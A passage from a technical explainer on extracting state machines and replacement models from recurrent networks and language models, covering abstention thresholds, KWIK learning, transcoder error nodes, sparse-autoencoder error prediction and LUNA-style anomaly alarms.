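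- In the *counting* network, the state stays in A for four 1s and always leaves on the fifth. The sixth then always meets the missing transition.

The table shows how likely each network is to have avoided the missing transition so far.

| Number of 1s | Machine's estimate | Sorted network | Counting network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0 |
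| 10 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0 |

The estimate is too low for one network at ten steps and too high for the other. To find out which description fits, a program can group the recorded moves from A by how many 1s came immediately before them. If a fifth of the moves in every group leave A, multiplication is justified. If the share varies between groups, the extractor should split A. A simpler precaution is to measure how often the machine agrees with the network one, two, five and ten steps ahead, and to use each rate as the confidence for predictions at that distance.

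#### Returning to the real state

The machine can start afresh whenever someone observes the system's internal state. Jacobsson suggests doing this with the extractor's division of the internal states. The program would look up which region contains the observed vector and put all the probability on the corresponding state element.

How often to look depends on the costs. Suppose the system is a machine in a factory that runs anyway, and reading its sensors costs 1. The model takes a wrong turn with a probability of 1% per step, every prediction after that is wrong until the next reading, and each wrong prediction costs 20. Reading the sensors after every k predictions has an average cost per prediction of roughly

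0.1 × (k + 1) + 1/k

The first part is the penalty for errors and the second is the penalty for readings. The total is lowest at k = 3, at 0.73, and is about 1.2 at k = 10.

Reading the internal state of a recurrent network takes much more computation if the network has not been running, because it must first process all the earlier inputs. If the machine predicts nine steps and abstains at the tenth, the network has to run for all ten, and the nine predictions have saved no computation. When the whole input sequence is available in advance, it makes sense to run the machine on it first and then use either the machine or the network for the whole sequence. Networks with very small weights don't need to process all the earlier inputs, because running them on the latest ones is enough.

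#### The chaotic map

Jacobsson tested how far ahead an extracted machine can predict with a system that is about as hard to predict as a deterministic system can be. It has no inputs, and its state is a single number that changes by the rule

s(t + 1) = a · s(t) · (1 − s(t))

The constant a determines the system's behavior. At a = 3.5, the state repeats a cycle of four values, and at a = 3.839 a cycle of three. At many higher values of a, the system is chaotic, meaning its state never repeats and tiny differences between two states grow with time. Jacobsson let the system run for 100,000 steps to settle and recorded the next 100,000. The output at each step showed only whether the number had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

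CrySSMEx needed two state elements for the four-value cycle, because rises and falls alternate in it, and three for the other cycle. It could not finish in the chaotic cases, because any region, however small, contains states that eventually behave differently from one another. Jacobsson stopped it after up to 20 rounds of splitting and merging and tested the machine from each round. He put the machine in the state element that matched the system's current state, ran both, and counted the steps until the machine's first wrong output.

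He did this for six values of a between 3.7 and 4. Later machines typically predicted more steps, but the averages stayed below 30. The number of state elements grew exponentially from round to round, and faster for higher values of a. The number per correctly predicted step also grew exponentially. At a = 4, the program ran out of memory after 15 rounds.

This is because small differences roughly double with each step at a = 4. To predict one step further, the machine needs regions half as wide, and so about twice as many. Predicting ten more steps takes about a thousand times as many state elements. Jacobsson suggests stopping the extraction when the gain from further rounds becomes too small, which limits the effort spent on building the model rather than on using it.

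Higher values of a do not always make the system harder to predict. At a = 3.85, which lies between two of the chaotic values, a machine with three state elements predicted the system indefinitely. The number of internal states and the appearance of the formula are therefore poor guides to how far ahead an extracted machine can predict.

The average number of steps before the first error is also a poor guide to when the machine should abstain. If the risk of an error were the same at every step, an average of 20 correct steps would mean a risk of 1 in 21 per step, and only the first prediction would have a confidence above 0.95. In a chaotic system, the risk is probably lower in the first few steps because a small difference takes time to grow, but setting a threshold would require the whole distribution of the step at which the first error occurs.

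#### Coarse and fine machines together

For noisy systems, Jacobsson proposes running all the machines in CrySSMEx's series side by side, since the early ones are less precise but more robust. The first machine has only one state element, so it is never wrong about the state element, but it can give only the overall frequencies of the outputs. In the A, B, C example, these are 74% for "-" and 26% for "+". Later machines make definite predictions, but these can be wrong.

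The program would use the coarser machines to correct the finer ones. To do this, it must record which state elements came from which as it splits and merges them. Suppose an earlier machine had a single state element, AB, in place of A and B. If noise has disturbed the system, the fine machine may put all its probability on C while an observation places the system in AB. The program can then move the fine machine's probability to A and B. In the recorded data, 700 transitions start in A and 299 in B, so it would assign 0.70 to A and 0.30 to B.

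Jacobsson didn't test the proposal, and it leaves open how to combine the machines' predictions. One option is to use the finest machine whose confidence exceeds the threshold and run the system itself if none does. Because all the machines come from the same recording, multiplying their probabilities would count the same observations several times. The coarse machines have fewer gaps partly because they merge states that may behave differently. A program should therefore calibrate the combination as a whole.

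### Learning from each fallback

Each time the model abstains and the system runs instead, the model gains an observation where it was weak. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, studied how many abstentions a learner needs if it must never give a wrong answer. In their setting, inputs arrive one at a time, and the learner either predicts the output or abstains and then observes it. A run fails if any prediction is off by more than ε. The probability of failure must be at most δ, and the number of abstentions must have a fixed limit.

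The limit has to hold even if an opponent chooses the inputs, whereas conformal prediction's guarantee fails when the source of the inputs changes. In 1988, Ronald Rivest and Robert Sloan had already studied learners that may answer "I don't know" but must never be wrong. However, these learners trained on random examples and only had to answer most new inputs from the same source.

The price of the stronger guarantee is an assumption about the system: the learner starts with a set of hypotheses, one of which must be true. If the set is finite and observations contain no noise, a simple *enumeration algorithm* is enough:

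1. Compute what each remaining hypothesis predicts for the new input.
2. If they all agree, give that answer. It must be correct, because the true hypothesis is among them.
3. If they disagree, abstain, observe the output and delete every hypothesis that predicted something else.

Each abstention rules out at least one hypothesis, and the true one always remains, so the number of abstentions is at most one less than the number of hypotheses.

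Suppose, for example, that the missing transition at C on 1 leads to A, B or C, that the network is deterministic, and that the program sees only its outputs. The program receives the sequence 0, 0, 1, which takes the network to C and then through the missing transition. Hypotheses A and B predict "-", and C predicts "+", so the program abstains. If the network outputs "-", that output rules out hypothesis C. When another 0 arrives, A would lead to B and an output of "-", while B would lead to C and an output of "+". The program abstains again, and the network's next output leaves one of the three hypotheses after two abstentions.

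The guarantee fails if the transition leads to a region that the machine doesn't have yet. Li and colleagues list adapting the method to cases where the truth lies outside the set of hypotheses as an open problem. This is a serious limitation for rule extraction, because a new transition often needs a new state element.

#### The price of never being wrong

One of their examples is a bar with a group of regular guests, one of whom starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain other guest is present to keep the peace. The owner wants to predict from the list of guests whether there will be a fight, but doesn't know who the two people are. With ten regulars, there are 1,024 possible groups, so an owner who memorizes what happened with each group might abstain 1,024 times. But there are only 10 × 9 = 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the enumeration algorithm abstains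 at most 89 times.

An owner who is willing to make mistakes could follow the majority of the remaining hypotheses. Each mistake rules out at least half of them, so at most six mistakes are needed to find the pair. With a penalty of 20 per error and 1 per abstention, the worst-case total is 120 for guessing and 89 for abstaining. If the penalty per error is only 10, guessing is better.

For some problems, the difference is far greater. Suppose a network approves an application only if the application has every feature on an unknown list. With n features, a learner that predicts a refusal whenever it is in doubt makes at most n + 1 mistakes. Li and colleagues note that a learner that must never be wrong may need to abstain on the order of 2 to the power of n/2 times. With 40 features, the first learner makes at most 41 mistakes, while the second may abstain about a million times. But a learner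 that guesses must find out afterwards when it was wrong, and someone who uses a model in place of the system often won't find out.

Noise adds to the number of abstentions. To estimate the probability of one outcome to within ε, the learner abstains

(1/(2ε²)) · ln(2/δ)

times. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 185 times, and for ε = 0.05 it is 738. The 300 observations at A on 1 are enough for a precision of about 0.08. After that, the learner stops abstaining, because its task was to know the probability. A user who needs the actual next output will still be wrong about one time in five there, so the learner's willingness to answer can't replace the cost threshold.

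#### What the fallbacks leave out

Observations from fallbacks are a biased sample because they come only from cases where the confidence was low. If a rule's confidence is 0.99 but it agrees with the network only 90% of the time, the machine answers whenever the rule applies and never receives the observations that would correct that confidence.

Random spot checks prevent this. If a program also runs the network on one in a hundred confident predictions, 10,000 uses of the rule produce about 100 checks. At a true rate of 90%, about ten of these will be disagreements, compared with the one implied by the rule's claimed rate. With a fallback cost of 1, the checks add an average of 0.01 to the cost of each confident prediction. They also give a fair sample for recalibration if the program stores them separately from the fallbacks.

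Random checks are also safer than letting the learner choose all its own questions. *Reliable prediction* discusses a similar arrangement in which the learner predicts a human's answers to questions when it expects to be reliable, and otherwise gathers training data. A learner that picks the most informative questions may ask strange ones, which is less likely if the questions come from a realistic source.

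### Planning with unknown transitions

A model can also help someone decide what to do to the system. Jacobsson imagines using an extracted machine to find the inputs most likely to produce a certain output within ten steps, or the fastest way into a certain state element. A robot with a machine extracted from its surroundings could plan its movements this way. The planner then has to deal with transitions nobody has observed.

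Suppose the A, B, C network is in C and the goal is to reach B. Two 0s should lead through A to B, although the first step has been observed only once. A single 1 might lead straight to B or to anywhere else. A planner that assumes the worst about unknown transitions chooses the 0s, while one that assumes the best tries the 1 and finds out where it leads.

Leaving gaps open, as CrySSMEx does, amounts to assuming the worst, because the probability lost through them never reaches the goal. Rescaling the probabilities can make a planner overconfident. Suppose the network is equally likely to be in B or C and the goal is A. Input 1 moves the probability in B to A and loses the probability in C. After rescaling, A has a probability of 1, so the plan looks certain to succeed, even though half the original probability was in C, where the effect of input 1 has never been observed. A planner that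 searches for the highest probability of success will tend to choose such plans.

Assuming the worst is safe, but it can keep a planner from ever finding a better route. In an example from Li and colleagues, a traveler chooses among three routes, and the cost of each road is a weighted sum of three known features with unknown weights. She takes the middle route and finds that it costs 13. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 fit everything she has seen and predict a cost of 14 for each of the other routes, so she could stay on the middle route forever, even though the top route actually costs 12.

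A more careful calculation separates the costs her observations determine from those they don't. The roads she has already used determine that the bottom route costs 14, whatever the weights are. The top route contains roads whose cost her observations don't determine. If she assumes those roads cost nothing, the top route comes to 12, so she tries it and finds it is the best. Had she assumed a high cost, she would never have left the middle route. With three features, this optimistic method takes a route other than the cheapest at most three times.

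Rmax, a planning algorithm that Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, applies this optimism to machines with random transitions. It counts the observations of each state-action pair. Until it has enough for a precise estimate, it treats the pair as unknown and assumes that it leads to the highest possible reward. The algorithm therefore either does nearly as well as possible with the pairs it knows or visits an unknown pair and learns something. Each pair needs only a limited number of visits, so the number of poor decisions is also limited. An extended version of the 2008 paper *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and colleagues, 2011) applies the framework to this kind of learning.

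The better assumption depends on whether a bad outcome can be undone. With a simulated system, a program can save the state, try an unknown transition and then restore the state, so an optimistic assumption can waste only computing time. On a real machine that could break, it is better to assume the worst case, and the planner should try an unknown transition only if all its possible results are tolerable.

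Planning also makes well-calibrated confidence too high, because the planner selects the plans that look best. Suppose it compares 20 plans that each succeed 80% of the time, estimating each plan's success rate from 25 separate observations. There is a 43% chance that at least one plan shows 24 or more successes and so appears to clear a threshold of 0.95. Holding back data for calibration doesn't help if the planner then searches through the calibrated estimates. If the system is a simulation, the user can let the planner search thousands of plans with the extracted model, then test the best few in the simulation itself before acting on any of them.

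## Extracted models of language models and the part they leave unexplained

Most of the systems discussed so far take few kinds of input, but a large language model accepts almost any text. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each depends on all the tokens before it. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁵ ten-token texts. With that vocabulary, a state machine with only 400 state elements would have 12.8 million pairs of state element and token, and a recording of a million tokens would leave at least 92% of them dead.

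Adding more state elements would not solve the problem. Suppose the task is to repeat a seven-digit phone number from the prompt. A state machine needs a different state for each possible number, which means ten million state elements for this task alone. A language model can do the task because it has access to every earlier token and doesn't have to compress the text into one fixed state.

Some extractors for language models therefore replace only part of the network and keep the rest. Others build a small state machine that can't reproduce the text but may still show when something unusual is happening.

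### Replacing part of the network

Most language models are transformers, which alternate two types of layer. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each token. MLPs consist of neurons, many of which respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, replaces the MLPs with a "cross-layer transcoder" made of features that are easier to interpret. One feature responds to sums in which one number ends in 6 and the other in 9.

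The transcoder computes

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_ℓ · x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ D_{k→ℓ} · a_k (over all layers k up to ℓ)

Here x_ℓ is the vector that arrives at layer ℓ, and a_ℓ lists how strongly each feature in that layer responds. JumpReLU sets weak responses to zero. ŷ_ℓ approximates the output of the MLP in layer ℓ using features from that layer and all earlier ones. Training minimizes the squared difference between ŷ_ℓ and the MLP's real output, plus a penalty for active features.

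The largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active per token on average. Its normalized reconstruction error was about 11.5%. A transcoder with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had an error of 21.7%.

The *replacement model* is the original network with the transcoder in place of its MLPs. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original completed correctly with a confidence below 80%, to exclude "boring" tokens. Agreement is probably higher on ordinary text, because much of it is easy to predict.

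The figure is low partly because errors build up. The transcoder learned from vectors inside the original network, but in the replacement model each layer receives vectors that earlier errors have changed. An extracted state machine has the same problem after a wrong transition.

Agreement can be much higher on a narrow task. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) tested a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters on 50 of the paper's own prompts for each stage of the task, and the replacement gave the same top token as the model 98.7% of the time. The paper concludes that a poor replacement can't explain why a certain kind of circuit seems to be missing from this model. That conclusion goes too far, because a replacement can produce the same token through a different computation.

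### Error nodes

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model so that it matches the original exactly. They run the original on the prompt and, for each token and layer, subtract the transcoder's output from the MLP's. The difference is the *error term*, which they add to the transcoder's output. They also copy from the original the attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from each earlier one, and the scaling factors used to normalize the network's vectors.

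This *local replacement model* always gives the same output as the original, so its fidelity is not evidence of quality. It also applies to only one prompt, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out. Suppose that on one prompt an MLP's output is (2.0, 1.0) and the transcoder's is (1.7, 1.2), so the error term is (0.3, −0.2). On another prompt, the MLP's output might be (0.5, 3.0) and the transcoder's (0.5, 2.1). Adding the old error term would give (0.8, 1.9), which is further from the MLP's output than the uncorrected transcoder output is.

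Ameisen and colleagues draw the computation as a graph that runs from the prompt's tokens through the active features to the output. Each error term appears as an *error node*, which influences other nodes but has no inputs of its own. Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on error nodes:

- *Completeness* is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or tokens instead of error nodes. Nodes with more influence on the output count for more.
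- *Replacement* is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens through features.

The replacement score is stricter than completeness because influence is lost at every step of a path, much as probability is lost in a machine with dead transitions. If every node gets 20% of its input from error nodes, completeness is 0.8. The replacement score is 0.8² = 0.64 if all paths have two steps, and 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41 if they have four.

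Real graphs show a similar pattern. On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Separate transcoders for each layer had almost the same completeness score, 0.78, but a replacement score of 0.37. They also produce longer paths, which on another prompt averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 2.3 for the cross-layer transcoder. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a program for training cross-layer transcoders, reports scores of about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement on two small models, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B.

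Graphs with fewer nodes are easier to read but explain less. When Ameisen and colleagues removed the less important nodes from one graph and counted them as errors, completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27.

#### Gaps without an error node

A graph can also score highly while leaving out part of the computation, because the local replacement model copies the attention patterns without explaining them. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to features that respond to the text after "(B)", but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, which seems to happen in the attention patterns. No error node marks this omission, so it doesn't lower the scores.

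Error nodes mark some gaps clearly. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model for malware in a prompt with scrambled capitals and misspelled words, and it refused. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show where the refusal came from. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the transcoder did badly because the prompt was so unlike typical text.

### Why an error term is not a confidence estimate

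An error term records exactly what the transcoder missed, but computing all the error terms for a prompt requires the output of every MLP in the original network. By the time they are available, the network has already produced its next token, so the error terms cannot help predict it.

The size of an error also doesn't give the probability that the two models agree, because its effect depends on the gap between the top scores. If the two most likely tokens have scores of 5.0 and 4.9, an error that shifts one score by 0.2 can change the prediction. If the scores are 9 and 4, even a shift of 2 leaves the prediction the same. Turning error size into confidence would require measuring how often the replacement model agrees with the original at each size.

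Error terms make a local replacement model match the original network exactly on one prompt. They might still help with predictions about an altered network, but they don't limit the errors in those predictions. When a researcher uses the model to predict the effect of suppressing a feature, the error terms keep their old values, whereas the original network's MLPs respond to the change. Ameisen and colleagues found that predicted and actual effects were fairly similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the differences then grew considerably from layer to layer.

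Another possible use is for long answers. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a *sparse autoencoder*, which rebuilds one of the network's internal vectors from a small number of features. The method flags a prompt if the reconstruction error is high or the reconstruction needs many features, and it can do so before the language model starts its answer. Running the model on a prompt usually takes much less computation than generating a long response, so a user could check the prompt, then decide whether to rely on an extracted model for the response.

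This flag directly measures the autoencoder's failure. The paper also treats a large error as a sign that the prompt is unfamiliar to the language model. Whether that inference holds depends on the autoencoder's training data, since it may do badly on medical text, for example, only because it was trained on very little of it.

### Predicting the size of the error

A replacement model would be more useful if it could estimate its errors without the original. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that such errors follow a regular pattern. They studied 329 sparse autoencoders for three language models: Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They ran the models on 300 texts of 1,024 tokens and dropped roughly the first 200 tokens of each, which are easier to reconstruct, leaving about 247,000 internal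 vectors. They fitted linear formulas to 150,000 of these vectors and tested the formulas on the rest.

The first formula predicts the squared length of the error from the internal vector x:

‖x − SAE(x)‖² ≈ a · x

where SAE(x) is the autoencoder's reconstruction. Engels and colleagues report that this explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in error size for every autoencoder. They also write that the figure was low in the first few layers and dropped steeply in the last few, so the range seems to apply mainly to the layers in between. Knowing only which token the model was reading gave much worse predictions.

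A second formula predicts the whole error vector, including its direction. It explained between 15% and 72% of the variance.

Predicting an autoencoder's error saves little computation, since anyone who has x can compute the error by subtraction. Computing a transcoder's error, however, requires the output of the original MLP. The replacement model produces its own version of the vector x_ℓ at every layer, and a linear formula could use this vector to estimate the size of the error without the original MLPs. Engels and colleagues did not test this. Their vectors came from the original network, and the formula might do worse on vectors that earlier errors have changed.

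The second formula could also supply part of the missing output, much like filling a dead transition with an average. The result would probably be closer to the original, but the added part would not consist of interpretable features.

#### What larger autoencoders leave out

Larger autoencoders mostly had trouble with the same tokens as smaller ones, so a user can find many of the tokens that a large autoencoder handles badly by testing a small one. In the middle layers, the part of the error that the linear formula couldn't predict hardly shrank as the autoencoders grew, provided the number of active features stayed about the same. New autoencoders that Engels and colleagues trained on this part alone reconstructed it poorly and found features that were less interpretable. Choosing the active features more carefully barely reduced this part of the error, while predicting it from the autoencoder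 outputs of earlier layers reduced it more.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, warns that researchers use the name "dark matter" for several different quantities. The predictable share of an autoencoder's error doesn't measure how much the autoencoder explains, because a large error can be easy to predict and a small one hard.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared general autoencoders for the larger Gemma model with autoencoders specialized for clinical text. On clinical text, the specialized ones left smaller errors, but the size and direction of those errors were harder to predict from the internal vector, probably because the specialized autoencoders had already learned most of the regular structure that made the general ones' errors predictable. If this holds more widely, an extracted model's warnings may become less reliable as the model improves, and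 will need recalibration after every round of training.

### State machines that flag unusual outputs

State machines for language models have mostly been used to warn of problems. In *LUNA*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2023) applied much the same procedure as for recurrent networks. The internal vectors of a Llama model with 7 billion parameters total 131,072 numbers per token, so they first compressed these to between 3 and 2,048. They then formed the state elements with a regular grid or by clustering. The machine has transition probabilities but no separate inputs, so it doesn't need a table with a column for every token.

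The program uses the machine to detect unusual inputs and false answers. For unusual inputs, it averages the transition probabilities along a text's path through the machine and raises an alarm if the average is low. For false answers, it gives each state element a truthfulness score, based on how many of the recorded answers that passed through it were true, and averages these scores along a new answer's path.

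The table shows AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal case looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| What the alarm should detect | Signal | Language model | Average AUC | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences rewritten in another style | Transition probability | Alpaca 7B | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Sentences rewritten in another style | Transition probability | Llama 2 7B | 0.63 | 0.85 |
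| Inputs altered to mislead the model | Transition probability | Alpaca 7B | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Inputs altered to mislead the model | Transition probability | Llama 2 7B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| False answers to questions | Truthfulness | Alpaca 7B | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| False answers to questions | Truthfulness | Llama 2 7B | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Programs that fail their tests (HumanEval) | Truthfulness | CodeLlama 13B | 0.69 | 0.90 |
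| Programs that fail their tests (MBPP) | Truthfulness | CodeLlama 13B | 0.67 | 0.73 |

These figures are probably too favorable. Song and colleagues tried 180 settings, but the averages include only those where normal and abnormal cases differed significantly, which were 20% to 64% of the settings, depending on the task. The last column shows the best result out of many. HumanEval, where the best result was highest, has only 164 problems.

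#### Rare paths and missing ones

The first alarm comes close to measuring the machine's ignorance, but it doesn't separate ambiguous moves from moves the machine has never seen. Suppose a text makes four moves that each have a probability of 0.5. Its average is 0.5, even if the machine has seen each move thousands of times. Another text makes three moves with a probability of 0.9 and one with a probability of 0 because it never occurred in the recording. Its average is 0.675, so it looks more normal. Counting the unseen moves separately would solve this problem. Song and colleagues count them, but only to judge the quality of a machine as a whole.

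A lack of recorded moves may still explain some of the machines' best results. For altered inputs to Alpaca, the four best machines used grids with at least ten billion cells. The recording can have covered only a tiny fraction of these, so an altered input probably reached many cells with no recorded moves.

The second alarm is trained on answers labeled true or false, so it estimates the language model's errors. An answer can trigger it even if its path through the machine has occurred many times.

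### Two kinds of failure

An extracted model can be ignorant where the language model does well, as with the scrambled malware request, which Claude 3.5 Haiku rightly refused. It can also predict the language model's answer correctly when that answer is false. If a language model always repeats a popular misconception, an alarm for false answers is a good reason to disbelieve the language model, but not to distrust an extracted model that predicts it will repeat the misconception.

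Much recent work on detection concerns the language model's errors. *HalluSAE* (2026) looks for sparse autoencoder features that are active when a model makes up facts. It reached an AUC of 0.93 on data like its training data and 0.80 on a different trivia set. An earlier detector, HaloScope, scored 0.84 on the first test and slightly less than HalluSAE on the second. HalluSAE's features can suggest why an answer is wrong, but its detection method doesn't depend on how well the autoencoder reconstructs the model's activations.

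Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, connect the two kinds of failure by treating each next token as a classification and applying methods designed to detect inputs that are unfamiliar to a classifier. These methods need no extra training and only one answer per question, and Liu and colleagues report strong results for errors in reasoning. This suggests that unfamiliarity and error often occur together in such tasks, though they are not the same. The methods detect what is unfamiliar to the language model itself and don't involve an extracted model.

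Internal vectors may also add less than their results suggest. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a strong detector from information about the model's output alone, then added internal states. Adding them raised the AUC by only about 0.004 for open-ended answers and 0.039 for multiple-choice questions. A state machine or autoencoder that reads internal vectors should beat a similar output-only baseline.

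### Testing these models as predictors

A detection score does not show whether an extracted model can predict a language model's behavior. A test of prediction could follow the same steps as for any other extracted model if the replacement model runs without error terms.

Language models make this harder, partly because many applications choose each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so even an exact copy will often produce a different text. The test should therefore compare probabilities, or set both models to choose the most likely token. Longer texts are also harder to match in full. With 98.7% agreement per token and independent errors, a 100-token answer would match completely only 27% of the time. For many purposes, it would be enough to predict something coarser, such as whether the language model will refuse.

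The confidence has to separate good predictions from bad ones. Suppose a replacement model agrees with the original on 50% of prompts overall, but on 80% of the quarter with the smallest predicted errors and 40% of the rest. The predicted error would be informative, though 80% agreement would still be too low for a user who needs 95%. The replacement model's own output probabilities might provide the same information with less computation, so the test should measure what the predicted error adds to them, as Li, Ma and Wang did for internal states. Withholding one type of text from the transcoder's training would show whether the predicted error rises on that type.

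A replacement model keeps the original's attention layers and typically has more features than the original has neurons, so running it may well take more computation than running the original. Anyone who wants a substitute that takes less computation would need to compare the replacement model with an ordinary small language model trained to imitate the large one.

The agreement rates of 50% and 98.7% are partial tests of this kind because they measure prediction without error terms, but they are only averages.

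*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) comes closer to using an extracted model as a predictor. It studies agents, which are language models that carry out tasks through a series of actions such as searching, editing a file or running a program. It builds small state machines from recordings of these actions, based on which action directly follows which. Building one takes milliseconds. The paper uses the machines to predict an agent's next step and whether the agent will fail, and to stop unpromising runs early.

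Predicting an agent's next step tests whether the machine agrees with the agent, which is different from predicting when the agent will fail. The approach is feasible because it ignores nearly all of the text. A machine with 20 kinds of action has only 400 possible transitions, so a modest recording can cover the common ones. The machine also needs no access to the agent's internal vectors.

An agent's next action after running a test depends on whether the test passed, so it is ambiguous in a machine that records only the type of each action. Missing transitions need the same care as in software logs. If no recorded agent submitted work without running the tests, for example, that move could be a sign of trouble, or the recording could just be too short to include it.
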